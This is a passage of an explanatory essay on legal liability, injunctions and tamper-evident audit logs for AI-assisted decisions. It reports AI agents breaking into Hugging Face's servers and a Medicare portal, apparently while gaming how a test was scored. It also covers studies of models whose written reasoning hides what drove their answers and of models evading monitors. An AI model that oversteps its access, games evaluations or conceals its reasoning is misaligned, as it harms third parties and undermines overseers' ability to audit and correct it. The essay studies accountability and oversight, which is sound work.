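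A company that tests its product may find evidence that the product is dangerous. Plaintiffs can use that evidence to show that the product caused their injuries and that the company knew of the risk, which could expose it to punitive damages. A company that never ran the test may be in a better position, although it cannot cite testing as proof of care. Ramakrishnan notes that this incentive not to test is familiar from lawsuits over toxic substances. He considers it more worrying for AI because much of the expertise is inside the companies, so the public depends on them to discover the risks.

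Requiring victims to prove causation also gives developers a reason to choose the riskier way to release a model. A developer can keep a model on its own servers, where it can log what people do with it, or publish the weights for anyone to run. Publishing is riskier, but it leaves the developer with no log, so if someone uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used.

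A firm may be able to decide whether there will be a record, which is a problem for anyone who relies on one. The chemical firm could buy an AI system that plans discharges without forecasting the solvent concentration, and the director would then have no warning to override. Weil's proposal to charge for near misses could give firms more reason to do this, since a logged forecast of disaster would increase what the firm owes. A court could still penalise a firm for failing to make the forecast, but it would first have to work out what the forecast would have been.

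Strict liability may not solve this problem, even though victims would not have to prove that the company was at fault. Ramakrishnan argues that evidence of fault would still lead juries to award more, and that evidence of causation would become more damaging. Under negligence, a developer that publishes its weights without good reason runs a higher risk of a jury finding it careless, and strict liability removes that deterrent.

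A legal rule could require the log or the test in advance without giving anyone the power to block the decision. That would still be an ex ante control, so some of these problems call for compulsory records rather than a hard stop.

### Harms larger than the developer

Ramakrishnan also applies the judgment-proof problem to AI. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The safer way carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the more profitable way carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it has some reason, because the extra care might persuade a jury that it was not at fault.

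In his second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety regimes, and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The last two columns of this table show the expected costs under strict liability, calculated from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's spending plus expected payment | Society's spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
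| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the basic one is best for the developer. Ramakrishnan expects negligence liability to give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better regimes. If the developer cares only about its average costs, this is true only of the advanced regime. If a court accepted that regime as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million the basic regime costs it. But if the court demanded the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to be safe from lawsuits, so it would do better to keep the basic regime and accept a 1 per cent chance of bankruptcy. The court would therefore get more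 safety by requiring only the advanced regime.

Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under a negligence rule, because trials are costly and uncertain and courts make mistakes. Weil's charge for near misses helps only if smaller accidents come first and the developer can pay for them.

A firm that already expects to be ruined may take even greater risks. Suppose the chemical firm, with its $50 million, has caused a $100 million spill, and the trial is two years away. Its owners expect to be left with nothing. They could start a venture with a 20 per cent chance of earning $80 million and an 80 per cent chance of causing another $100 million spill. If it succeeds, they pay for the first spill and keep $30 million. If it fails, they still end up with nothing. The venture is attractive to them even though it loses $64 million on average when everyone's losses are counted.

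Ramakrishnan fears that an AI developer in financial trouble might race even faster towards more powerful systems, which economists call gambling for resurrection. His prediction is theoretical, and he offers no case of an AI developer behaving this way. A negligence rule might restrain the developer a little, since recklessness after the first disaster could turn the jury against it. Anyone with the power to suspend the developer's operations could end the gamble, whereas a larger penalty could not.

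### Ramakrishnan's change of view

In September 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, was the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed regulation might be premature because people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In his 2026 article he says that people still understand little about AI safety, but that the dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

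He cites OpenAI's June 2026 report that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, Anthropic's delay in releasing a model because of its hacking abilities, and the July attack on Hugging Face. Weil, by contrast, took that attack as a reason for stricter liability.

The two also disagree about what negligence covers. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that it covers only failures to take precautions. If nobody knows how to prevent a model from behaving dangerously, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Courts have held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use, and he sees no reason to treat a dangerous model differently. If he is right, a jury could find the chemical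 firm negligent for opening the valves at all, however carefully the director opened them.

He considers several ways to strengthen liability. Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harms, fail to disclose them, or don't use independent auditors. They could also make directors and officers pay personally after some catastrophes, since their own money would otherwise be safe if the company failed. He doubts these changes would be enough. He thinks the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must empower officials or independent private firms to check that they do so in time.

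That is a call for supervision, which is broader than a power to stop particular decisions. He would also keep lawsuits as a backstop, since regulators may lack expertise or come under the industry's influence. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives another reason to keep both. Some harms appear only once people use an AI system, so even a careful assessment beforehand will miss them, and somebody still has to compensate the victims.

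### Why courts issue injunctions

Courts already have the power to stop decisions through injunctions, which are orders that forbid or require an act. Anyone who disobeys one risks punishment for contempt. Judges don't usually issue an injunction if money would restore the injured person to their earlier position. Money cannot restore the river, so only an order issued before the discharge can protect it.

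American courts call such harm irreparable. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court set out what a plaintiff must show to obtain a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. The plaintiff must be likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, the balance of hardships must favour the plaintiff, and the order must be in the public interest.

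Irreparable harm alone therefore does not justify an injunction. *Winter* concerned naval exercises off California with sonar that might injure whales. The Court lifted two restrictions on the sonar because it thought the navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm. In *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987), the Court said that money can seldom make up for environmental damage, which is often permanent. Yet it refused to halt oil exploration off Alaska, partly because it thought damage was unlikely. In both cases, judges weighed the disadvantages of a stop, as defenders of the override want someone to do.

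Purely financial losses rarely qualify as the irreparable harm needed for an injunction, but some American courts make an exception if the defendant is likely to be insolvent before the case ends. Damages are worth little against such a judgment-proof defendant, even though money would fully repair the harm.

An injunction also requires someone to reach a judge in time. If the director opens the valves on Friday night and local anglers find dead fish on Saturday, an injunction would come too late to save the fish. A log would help only if it alerted the regulator as soon as the director overrode the warning and the discharge could wait a few hours.

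In American federal courts, a private plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction must normally provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrongful. This partly answers the complaint that people who control a block are not accountable for how they use it. A similar rule could make the owner of an automatic block pay for a needless shutdown, although it might also make the owner too reluctant to use it.

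### Forbidding an act and pricing it

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described the choice between injunctions and damages in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take something must first agree on a price with its owner, who can refuse. Under a liability rule, they can take or destroy it without permission but must pay a price that a court sets. Under a rule of inalienability, which covers a few things such as a person's freedom from slavery, the law forbids the transfer even if the owner would agree.

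If anglers have a right to a clean river, a property rule lets them stop a firm from discharging waste into it unless the firm persuades them to accept the discharge. A liability rule lets the firm discharge the waste and compensate them afterwards. Accountability without prevention works like a liability rule, since those who override a right have to pay for it but can still do it.

Calabresi and Melamed saw good reasons for liability rules. If the firm needed permission from ten thousand anglers, a few could hold out for enormous sums and might block a discharge that would benefit almost everyone. A court can avoid this by setting the compensation itself.

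New York's highest court made that choice in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970). Neighbours of a cement plant near Albany complained of dirt, smoke and vibration, and the court agreed that the plant was a nuisance. But the owners had invested more than $45 million in it, and the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000. The court allowed the plant to keep running if its owners paid the neighbours for those losses. A dissenting judge objected that this amounted to licensing a continuing wrong.

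The plant's owners could pay, and the court believed it could measure the harm. Supporters of a power to stop argue that a liability rule fails without both conditions. If a court undervalues a fishery, or the firm cannot pay the full damages, the firm pays less than the fishery was worth. Future generations also lose the fishery, but they cannot bargain or sue. That may be a reason to give the veto to a regulator instead of the anglers, who might accept less money for it than the river is worth to their grandchildren.

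Calabresi and Melamed also describe a rule under which the neighbours can stop the pollution but must compensate the polluter. This rule would suit cases where the harm is permanent but the firm has done nothing wrong. Those who use the power to stop must pay for it, so they have a reason to use it only when the river is worth more to them than the discharge is to the firm.

### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

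An AI system that carries out decisions could also refuse some of them itself. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break a broad set of important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even if the person in charge orders it. The agents would serve that person loyally within those limits. The paper calls agents that would break the law for their masters "AI henchmen".

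People who give unlawful orders usually need other people to carry them out, who may refuse, resign or tell someone. If obedient AI agents replace those people, that check disappears. Punishing the person who gave the order is a poor substitute if that person has legal immunity or influence over the prosecutors.

Earlier proposals to build the law into software mostly relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think AI systems can now do better because they can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. This partly answers Kroll's point that a guarantee needs a rule that someone can write in advance, since the system could apply a general standard to a case nobody had listed.

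At the chemical plant, a law-following system that operated the valves would refuse any discharge that broke the firm's permit, whatever reason the director typed. That would be a hard stop as long as the director could not open the valves by hand or switch to a more obedient system. Such a system would not prevent a lawful but harmful discharge, or a foolish trade that broke no law.

The system could also get the law wrong, as New York's MyCity chatbot did. The law sometimes excuses an act that prevents a greater harm, so the system might have to judge whether the cracked tank was about to burst. A trained refusal is also weaker than an interlock on the valves. The models that broke into Hugging Face's servers give us reason to doubt that current systems will reliably obey the law.

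In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan also suggests applying the idea after harm has occurred. If an AI agent did something that would be a crime or a deliberate civil wrong for a human, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer had been negligent. The developer would then have a financial reason to make the refusals work, at least for harms it could afford to pay for.

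## Whether the record can show who decided what

The case for deterrence depends on the log making liability more likely. This happens only if a court trusts the log and can tell from it who decided to open the valves and what that person knew. But the firm keeps the log, and the firm would often be better off if the court could do neither.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Anyone with the right password can edit an ordinary log without leaving a trace. After the fish die, an employee could lower the logged solvent forecast so that the director's decision looks harmless. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such an edit but does not prevent it.

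It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. Suppose the plant's log contains three entries for Friday night:

1. At 22:10 the system forecasts 80 milligrams of solvent per litre. The software computes the hash of this entry.
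2. At 22:11 the system advises against the discharge. The software adds the hash of entry 1 to the text and computes the hash of the whole.
3. At 22:14 the director overrides the advice. This entry contains the hash of entry 2.

The hash of entry *i* is h(i) = H(entry i, h(i − 1)), where H is the hash function. If someone later changes the forecast to 8 milligrams, the hash of entry 1 no longer matches the copy in entry 2. To hide the change, they must also recompute the hash of every later entry.

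A computer can do that quickly, so the software also signs each entry with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but an insider who lacks the secret key cannot sign the altered entries.

An insider who controls the whole machine can still rewrite the entire log. Zhang (2026) built a logging system and acknowledges in *Right to History* that it offers no defence against someone who stops the program, alters the stored entries and rebuilds the hashes. The chemical firm has that much control over its own servers. The remedy is to send the latest hash to an outsider as the log grows. If the regulator received it at midnight on Friday, the firm could not rewrite Friday's entries on Monday without producing a hash that differed from the regulator's copy. That copy would also expose the deletion of the last few entries, which could otherwise go unnoticed because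 the shorter chain would still look intact.

The regulator does not need to see the log to do this. Zhang's system hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs until one is left, forming a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the firm supplies the entry and one hash from each level of the tree. A log of 10,000 entries requires 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, and a log twice as long requires one more hash. The firm could therefore prove to a court that the override was in the log at midnight without disclosing the other entries.

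### What an intact log cannot prove

These techniques protect an entry only after someone has made it. If a sensor reads too high, the log preserves the wrong number. If the director typed "tanks at capacity" when the tanks were half empty, the log shows only that someone typed it. The name on the entry may also be wrong, because a signature identifies only a key, and a colleague could have used the director's terminal.

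Nobody can restore an event that the system never recorded. Nian and colleagues add that signing a log later protects it only against changes made after the signing. A firm that starts signing its logs the morning after the discharge cannot prove that nobody altered Friday's entries overnight.

People can also influence a decision without leaving anything in the log. Suppose the director's boss phones at 22:12 and tells him to empty the tanks whatever the computer advises. The log then shows the decision as the director's alone. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a method for assigning responsibility among AI agents, robots and their human supervisors, but concede that an auditor who works from the record cannot see instructions given outside it. Managers who know that the AI system logs everything have more reason to give such instructions by phone.

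### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can decide whether an AI agent broke a rule and who was responsible. They wrote the conditions for agents that act through software tools, but the conditions also apply to the plant.

| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | How the plant's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
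| Action recoverability | What the system and the people did | It contains a command to the valves but not which valves or how far they opened |
| Lifecycle coverage | What happened during the rest of the run | It omits that the director changed the input data twice to make the warning go away |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a stated rule | It omits the time of an approval that had to come first |
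| Responsibility attribution | Who set the action in motion, through every intermediary | It names the agent that opened the valves but not whoever instructed that agent |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | An administrator can edit it without leaving a trace |

A single missing field, such as the time of an approval, can prevent an auditor from reaching a verdict. Suppose the plant needs the environmental manager's prior approval to discharge more than 50 milligrams per litre. The log records a concentration of 80 milligrams per litre, the valves opening at 22:15, and the manager's approval, but not when she gave it. She may have approved the discharge at 22:05, or only on Monday, to protect the director. The log is consistent with both, so the auditor cannot determine whether the plant complied.

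More data of the same kind would not help, since even ten thousand sensor readings from that night would not show when the manager gave her approval. If the software never stores approval times, they will be missing for every discharge above the limit. Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from calling a field "required". Its practical use is to make firms and regulators choose the rules they want to check before anyone designs the log.

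The result applies only to rules that a computer can check, such as a requirement that approval come before an action. A computer can't check for negligence this way, because no field in the record can show whether a decision was reasonable.

None of the earlier proposals and tools that Nian and colleagues surveyed met all five conditions. Their evidence about software in use is less direct, because they looked for security weaknesses and did not measure the records themselves. They scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 weaknesses, 269 of which they classed as critical. They argue that a system with weak security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The count may also include false alarms. When they scanned another agent system with a later version of the same tool, it classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms.

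### Attributing actions after the logs have gone

Logs also go missing for innocent reasons. One agent's output may end up in a report or an email with no note of which agent wrote it, and several firms may each hold part of the history.

Nian and colleagues tested a method for such cases. The method slightly shifts each agent's word choices as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later use the patterns to infer which agent wrote which passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method assigned between 82 and 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it attributed 21.51 to 24.45 per cent correctly, compared with 0 to 4.17 per cent for the other methods they tested.

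A blind guess among four agents would be right a quarter of the time, so this measure presumably requires more than one correct name. Even so, a court could do little with a method that fails in more than three cases out of four. The method works only if someone set it up before the agents wrote anything, so it would not help an investigation into a firm that had not prepared. It also cannot show whether an agent followed a rule, or repair a record that somebody has altered.

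Nian and colleagues developed the tools behind all these results themselves, which they list as a limitation. They have also not yet run a full audit, from raw log to verdict, on a working system.

### Whether a model's written reasoning explains its actions

Many current AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a firm can log that text. The text appears to explain the system's advice. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether such text is accurate.

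In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed what changed the answer.

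Researchers find the problem less often when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the same question the other way round. Sometimes a model answered "yes" to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, which suggests that it had settled on "yes" first. This happened with 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

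The difficulty of the task also affects how reliable a model's written reasoning is. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had trouble hiding their purpose when a task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. If the plant's system has to calculate the solvent concentration in several stages, the written calculation is probably a fair guide to how it got the number. It is a weaker guide to why the system then advised against the discharge, because the system could have reached that conclusion without writing anything down.

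All three studies tested models that have since been replaced, so their percentages do not describe today's systems. Investigators still use models' written reasoning, with some caution. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied the behaviour and reasoning of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It concluded only that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored.

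In the case against the director, the court needs to know what he saw on the screen, which the log can record exactly. Why the system gave its advice hardly matters there. The model's reasons matter more if the forum wants to know whether the developer built a defective system. The forum would then do better to run the system again with altered inputs than to rely on the explanation the system generates. Du and Chen's method does this by removing a suspected cause, replaying the events and checking whether the harm still occurs. The replay is exact only if the firm has kept the same model and settings. If the model runs on another company's servers and its answers vary, the auditor has to repeat the replay many times and can establish only a probability.

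### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some logs compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that judge people's creditworthiness and those that act as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity.

Article 12 requires that such a system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks, check on the system after its sale and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider, which is usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 imposes the same minimum on deployers for the logs they control. It also requires them to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

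In February 2026, Zhang gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, which was correct under the law at the time. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

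These articles require much less than Nian and colleagues ask for. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, and those logs must identify the people who checked a match. For other systems, the three articles do not expressly require the log to show who overrode the advice or why, and they do not mention hashes or signatures. Technical standards may add such details. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when pollution may go unnoticed for years.

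The Act may not cover either of the cases used here. Its list of high-risk uses does not include advising a bank's traders, and probably does not include planning a chemical firm's discharges. Other laws may require records in both industries, but those records would not necessarily include what the AI system advised.

### Two incidents that the logs did not reveal in time

A log can be complete and still go unread. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were the likely attackers.

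Once people knew where to look, they could reconstruct a great deal that no human witness could have described. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

The attack also led OpenAI to search its older records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the search uncovered an earlier incident in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government believes the agent reached no personal data.

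Documents released by the Australian parliament show how long each step took. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the access took place on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had written it up by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI notified the government 29 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.

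The Australian case supports both views. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged that the government's own systems had not detected the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), so without OpenAI's records people might never have learned of it. But those records had no effect for almost two months, and for another month only OpenAI knew what they contained. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to make reporting compulsory.

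Detection can be much faster if software checks the log as it grows. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models during tests and gets an alert when one uses the internet unexpectedly. He said this monitoring let the company tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports. This is the company's own account of a single case.

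Searching old logs takes a lot of work without one. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases involving Australian sites.

Unlike the plant director, no one in either incident overrode a warning. The agent in the Medicare case ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its log can show what it did on the portal, but may not include the earlier decision by the people who chose those settings.

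### Many hands

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. At the plant, the developer set the threshold for the warning, a maintenance manager postponed the repair of the treatment unit, the finance department refused to pay for tanker lorries, and the director opened the valves. Even with a perfect record of all four decisions, a court would have to decide how much each one mattered.

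Automated methods tend to look for one culprit. Du and Chen cite a benchmark called Who&When, which tests whether software can find the cause of a failure in a group of AI agents. When a language model was asked to read the log and judge the cause, the best methods identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time.

They point out that searching for a single culprit also misrepresents some events. Two people may each give an order that would have been enough on its own to open the valves. A third order may have no effect because the valves are already open. A supervisor who had a duty to halt the discharge may have done nothing, which leaves no action in the log to blame.

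Du and Chen give each person or agent a grade, using a formula from earlier work by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other decisions that would have to change before this one became decisive. Suppose eleven managers vote unanimously for the discharge and six votes are enough. One manager's vote would be decisive only if five of the others had voted no, so k is 5 and each manager's responsibility is one sixth. If the vote had been six to five, each of the six who voted yes would have a responsibility of 1.

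The eleven managers' grades add up to eleven sixths, so they are not shares of the blame, and a court could not use them directly to divide the damages. A manager's grade also falls when more colleagues vote the same way, even though his own conduct is unchanged, and many people would find that too lenient.

Someone can cause harm without being at fault. Suppose a saboteur decides to open the valves only if a colleague files her routine tank report. The report is one of the causes of the discharge, but the colleague has done nothing wrong. Du and Chen therefore count someone as culpable only if they both caused the harm and breached a duty set down in advance. They offer a proof that no one who followed the rules will be found culpable under their method, provided that all influence passes through the record and nobody steals a key.

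Their experimental evidence is more limited. They tested the method partly on incidents they built from public records of robot accidents. When nobody was at fault, their method blamed no one, while the language-model judges always named someone.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways its maker could not have predicted and its operator cannot correct. If neither has enough control, Matthias concluded, society must either stop using such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

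A log cannot close this gap, because the problem is a lack of control rather than a lack of evidence. But the gap may be narrower than Matthias thought, because people can be responsible for using a machine they know is unpredictable. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that releasing a dangerous AI model can itself be negligent. Strict liability, which Weil favours, would at least compensate victims, although it does not show that anyone deserves blame.

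The responsibility gap does not apply to the plant director, because he had an accurate forecast, understood it and could have kept the valves shut. Matthias's argument applies more to systems that carry out decisions themselves, such as the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

### The nearest human

Even if many people share responsibility, blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, a human operator with little control may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

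One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Elish argues that the operators took much of the blame for a failure that the control room's design had helped to cause. A log of the commands would have contained the same misleading information as the light.

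A more recent case left much better data. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car's data showed that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. A camera inside the car showed that the safety driver had been looking down. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

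The driver deserved some of the blame because she had failed to do her job. But the camera pointed at her, and there was no similar recording of the managers deciding how to supervise drivers during long, dull test runs.

The chemical firm's log has the same bias. It records the director's name and the minute he lifted the warning. Unless the firm also records who postponed the repair and who refused to pay for the tanker lorries, a prosecutor will have ready evidence against the director but will have to search for evidence against the others.

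## Whether regulators, shareholders and prosecutors act on the record

An intact log that names everyone who contributed to the discharge still has no consequences until someone outside the firm obtains it and decides to act. Regulators, shareholders, prosecutors and injured claimants can all do this, but they have different rights to the record and must prove different things. The table describes American law, except for the Citigroup fines, which were British. The times each come from a single case.

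| Forum | How it can get the record | What it must prove | What a logged override adds | Time taken in one case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Inspection or written demand | Breach of a permit or rule, often regardless of intent | A reason for a larger penalty or a criminal referral | Citigroup: two years to the fines | Fine, corrective order, suspension |
| Shareholders | Formal request to the company, mostly for board papers | That the directors acted in bad faith | Little, unless the board heard about it | Boeing: almost three years to a settlement | Payment to the company, changes to its board |
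| Prosecutor | Grand jury subpoena or search warrant | A crime, usually including knowledge or intent, beyond reasonable doubt | Evidence of what the person knew | Boeing: 22 months to the first settlement, over six years to the end of the case | Fine, prison for individuals, or a settlement |
| Injured claimants | Disclosure during a lawsuit | Fault or a defective product, and that it caused their loss | Evidence of fault, and perhaps punitive damages | Boeing: over six years to the first jury verdict | Compensation |

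### Regulators

Regulators have the easiest access to records because they can ask for them before they suspect anyone. Under the Clean Water Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can enter a plant, copy its records and require it to supply information. A firm with a discharge permit must also report on itself, within 24 hours if a breach may endanger health or the environment.

A discharge above the permit limit is a violation regardless of what the plant director knew. The EPA would therefore need the pollution readings to win its case, but not evidence of the override. The override would matter later, when a judge set the penalty or the agency decided whether to refer the case to prosecutors. The EPA can also order the firm to stop, whereas a prosecutor or an angler has to persuade a judge to order it.

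In the year to September 2024, the EPA concluded 1,851 civil cases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought 583 enforcement actions and won orders for $8.2 billion, more than half of it from one cryptocurrency company, Terraform Labs. A firm can't work out its chance of facing a penalty from these counts, because nobody knows how many violations the agencies missed. Both agencies have also changed leadership since then.

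Some penalties are tiny compared with the company's sales. According to a shareholder complaint summarised by the Delaware judge Zurn (2021) in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) flagged twenty safety violations at the aircraft maker Boeing between 2000 and 2020, with fines ranging from $6,000 to $13 million. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million, with up to $24 million more depending on whether it carried out a five-year programme of improvements. Its sales that year were about $96 billion, so it took in $12 million roughly every hour.

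On 30 September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was conducting an inquiry into AI developers. OpenAI had already disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and its models' unexpected contact with several US government websites. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency did not say whether it had found any violations. Two weeks later, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which it confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

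The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages and cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Through them, the agency can obtain internal records that the companies could otherwise keep private. It also intends to question senior executives under oath.

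The FTC has weaker remedies than its demands might suggest. It enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach. It must first obtain an order against the company and can then seek penalties if the company disobeys. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers. States have their own consumer laws, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week.

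### Shareholders

Shareholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf if the directors' failures cost it money. Lawyers call this a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Shareholders cannot sue the directors for harming a river. If the discharge saved the company money and nobody fined it, there is no loss to recover, and the shareholders may welcome the savings.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the *Caremark* decision of 1996 established that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Carelessness alone does not breach this duty. Shareholders can prove a breach by showing that the board made no effort to set up a reporting system for a central risk, or that it had a system but consciously ignored its warnings.

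The claim belongs to the company, so the shareholders must also explain why the board can't decide for itself whether to sue. They must give specific facts suggesting that a majority of the directors may be liable. Zurn calls this "extremely difficult". *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) lists her ruling among several recent ones that let such claims proceed after product safety failures.

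One override on a Friday night would not meet the *Caremark* test, since the directors could hardly have known about it. The shareholders would have a better case if the directors had received a quarterly report listing forty overridden warnings and never discussed it. They might also succeed if a chemical firm's board had no way at all of hearing about toxic discharges.

Delaware courts are reluctant to apply *Caremark* to bad business decisions. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because it attributed the bank's losses to business risk. A claim over a trader's override that cost a bank money but broke no law would probably fail for the same reason.

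Before suing, shareholders can ask for company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, and some credible evidence of that wrongdoing. For years they could sometimes obtain emails and other internal documents this way. In March 2025 Delaware limited this open-ended right to a list of records, mainly board and committee minutes, papers given to the board, and annual financial statements.

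The plant's log is not on that list, but a summary of overrides prepared for the board would be. A shareholder could obtain the log only in unusual circumstances, for example by showing a compelling need for it and proving with clear and convincing evidence that it was essential. Whether shareholders learn of an override may therefore depend on someone choosing to tell the directors about it.

Missing records can still count against a company. In Boeing's case, the court was willing to infer that helpful information did not exist if it was missing from the documents the company had produced, according to the law firm Weil (2021; unrelated to the law professor Gabriel Weil). A court may find that inference harder to justify now that companies can lawfully hand over less.

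### Prosecutors

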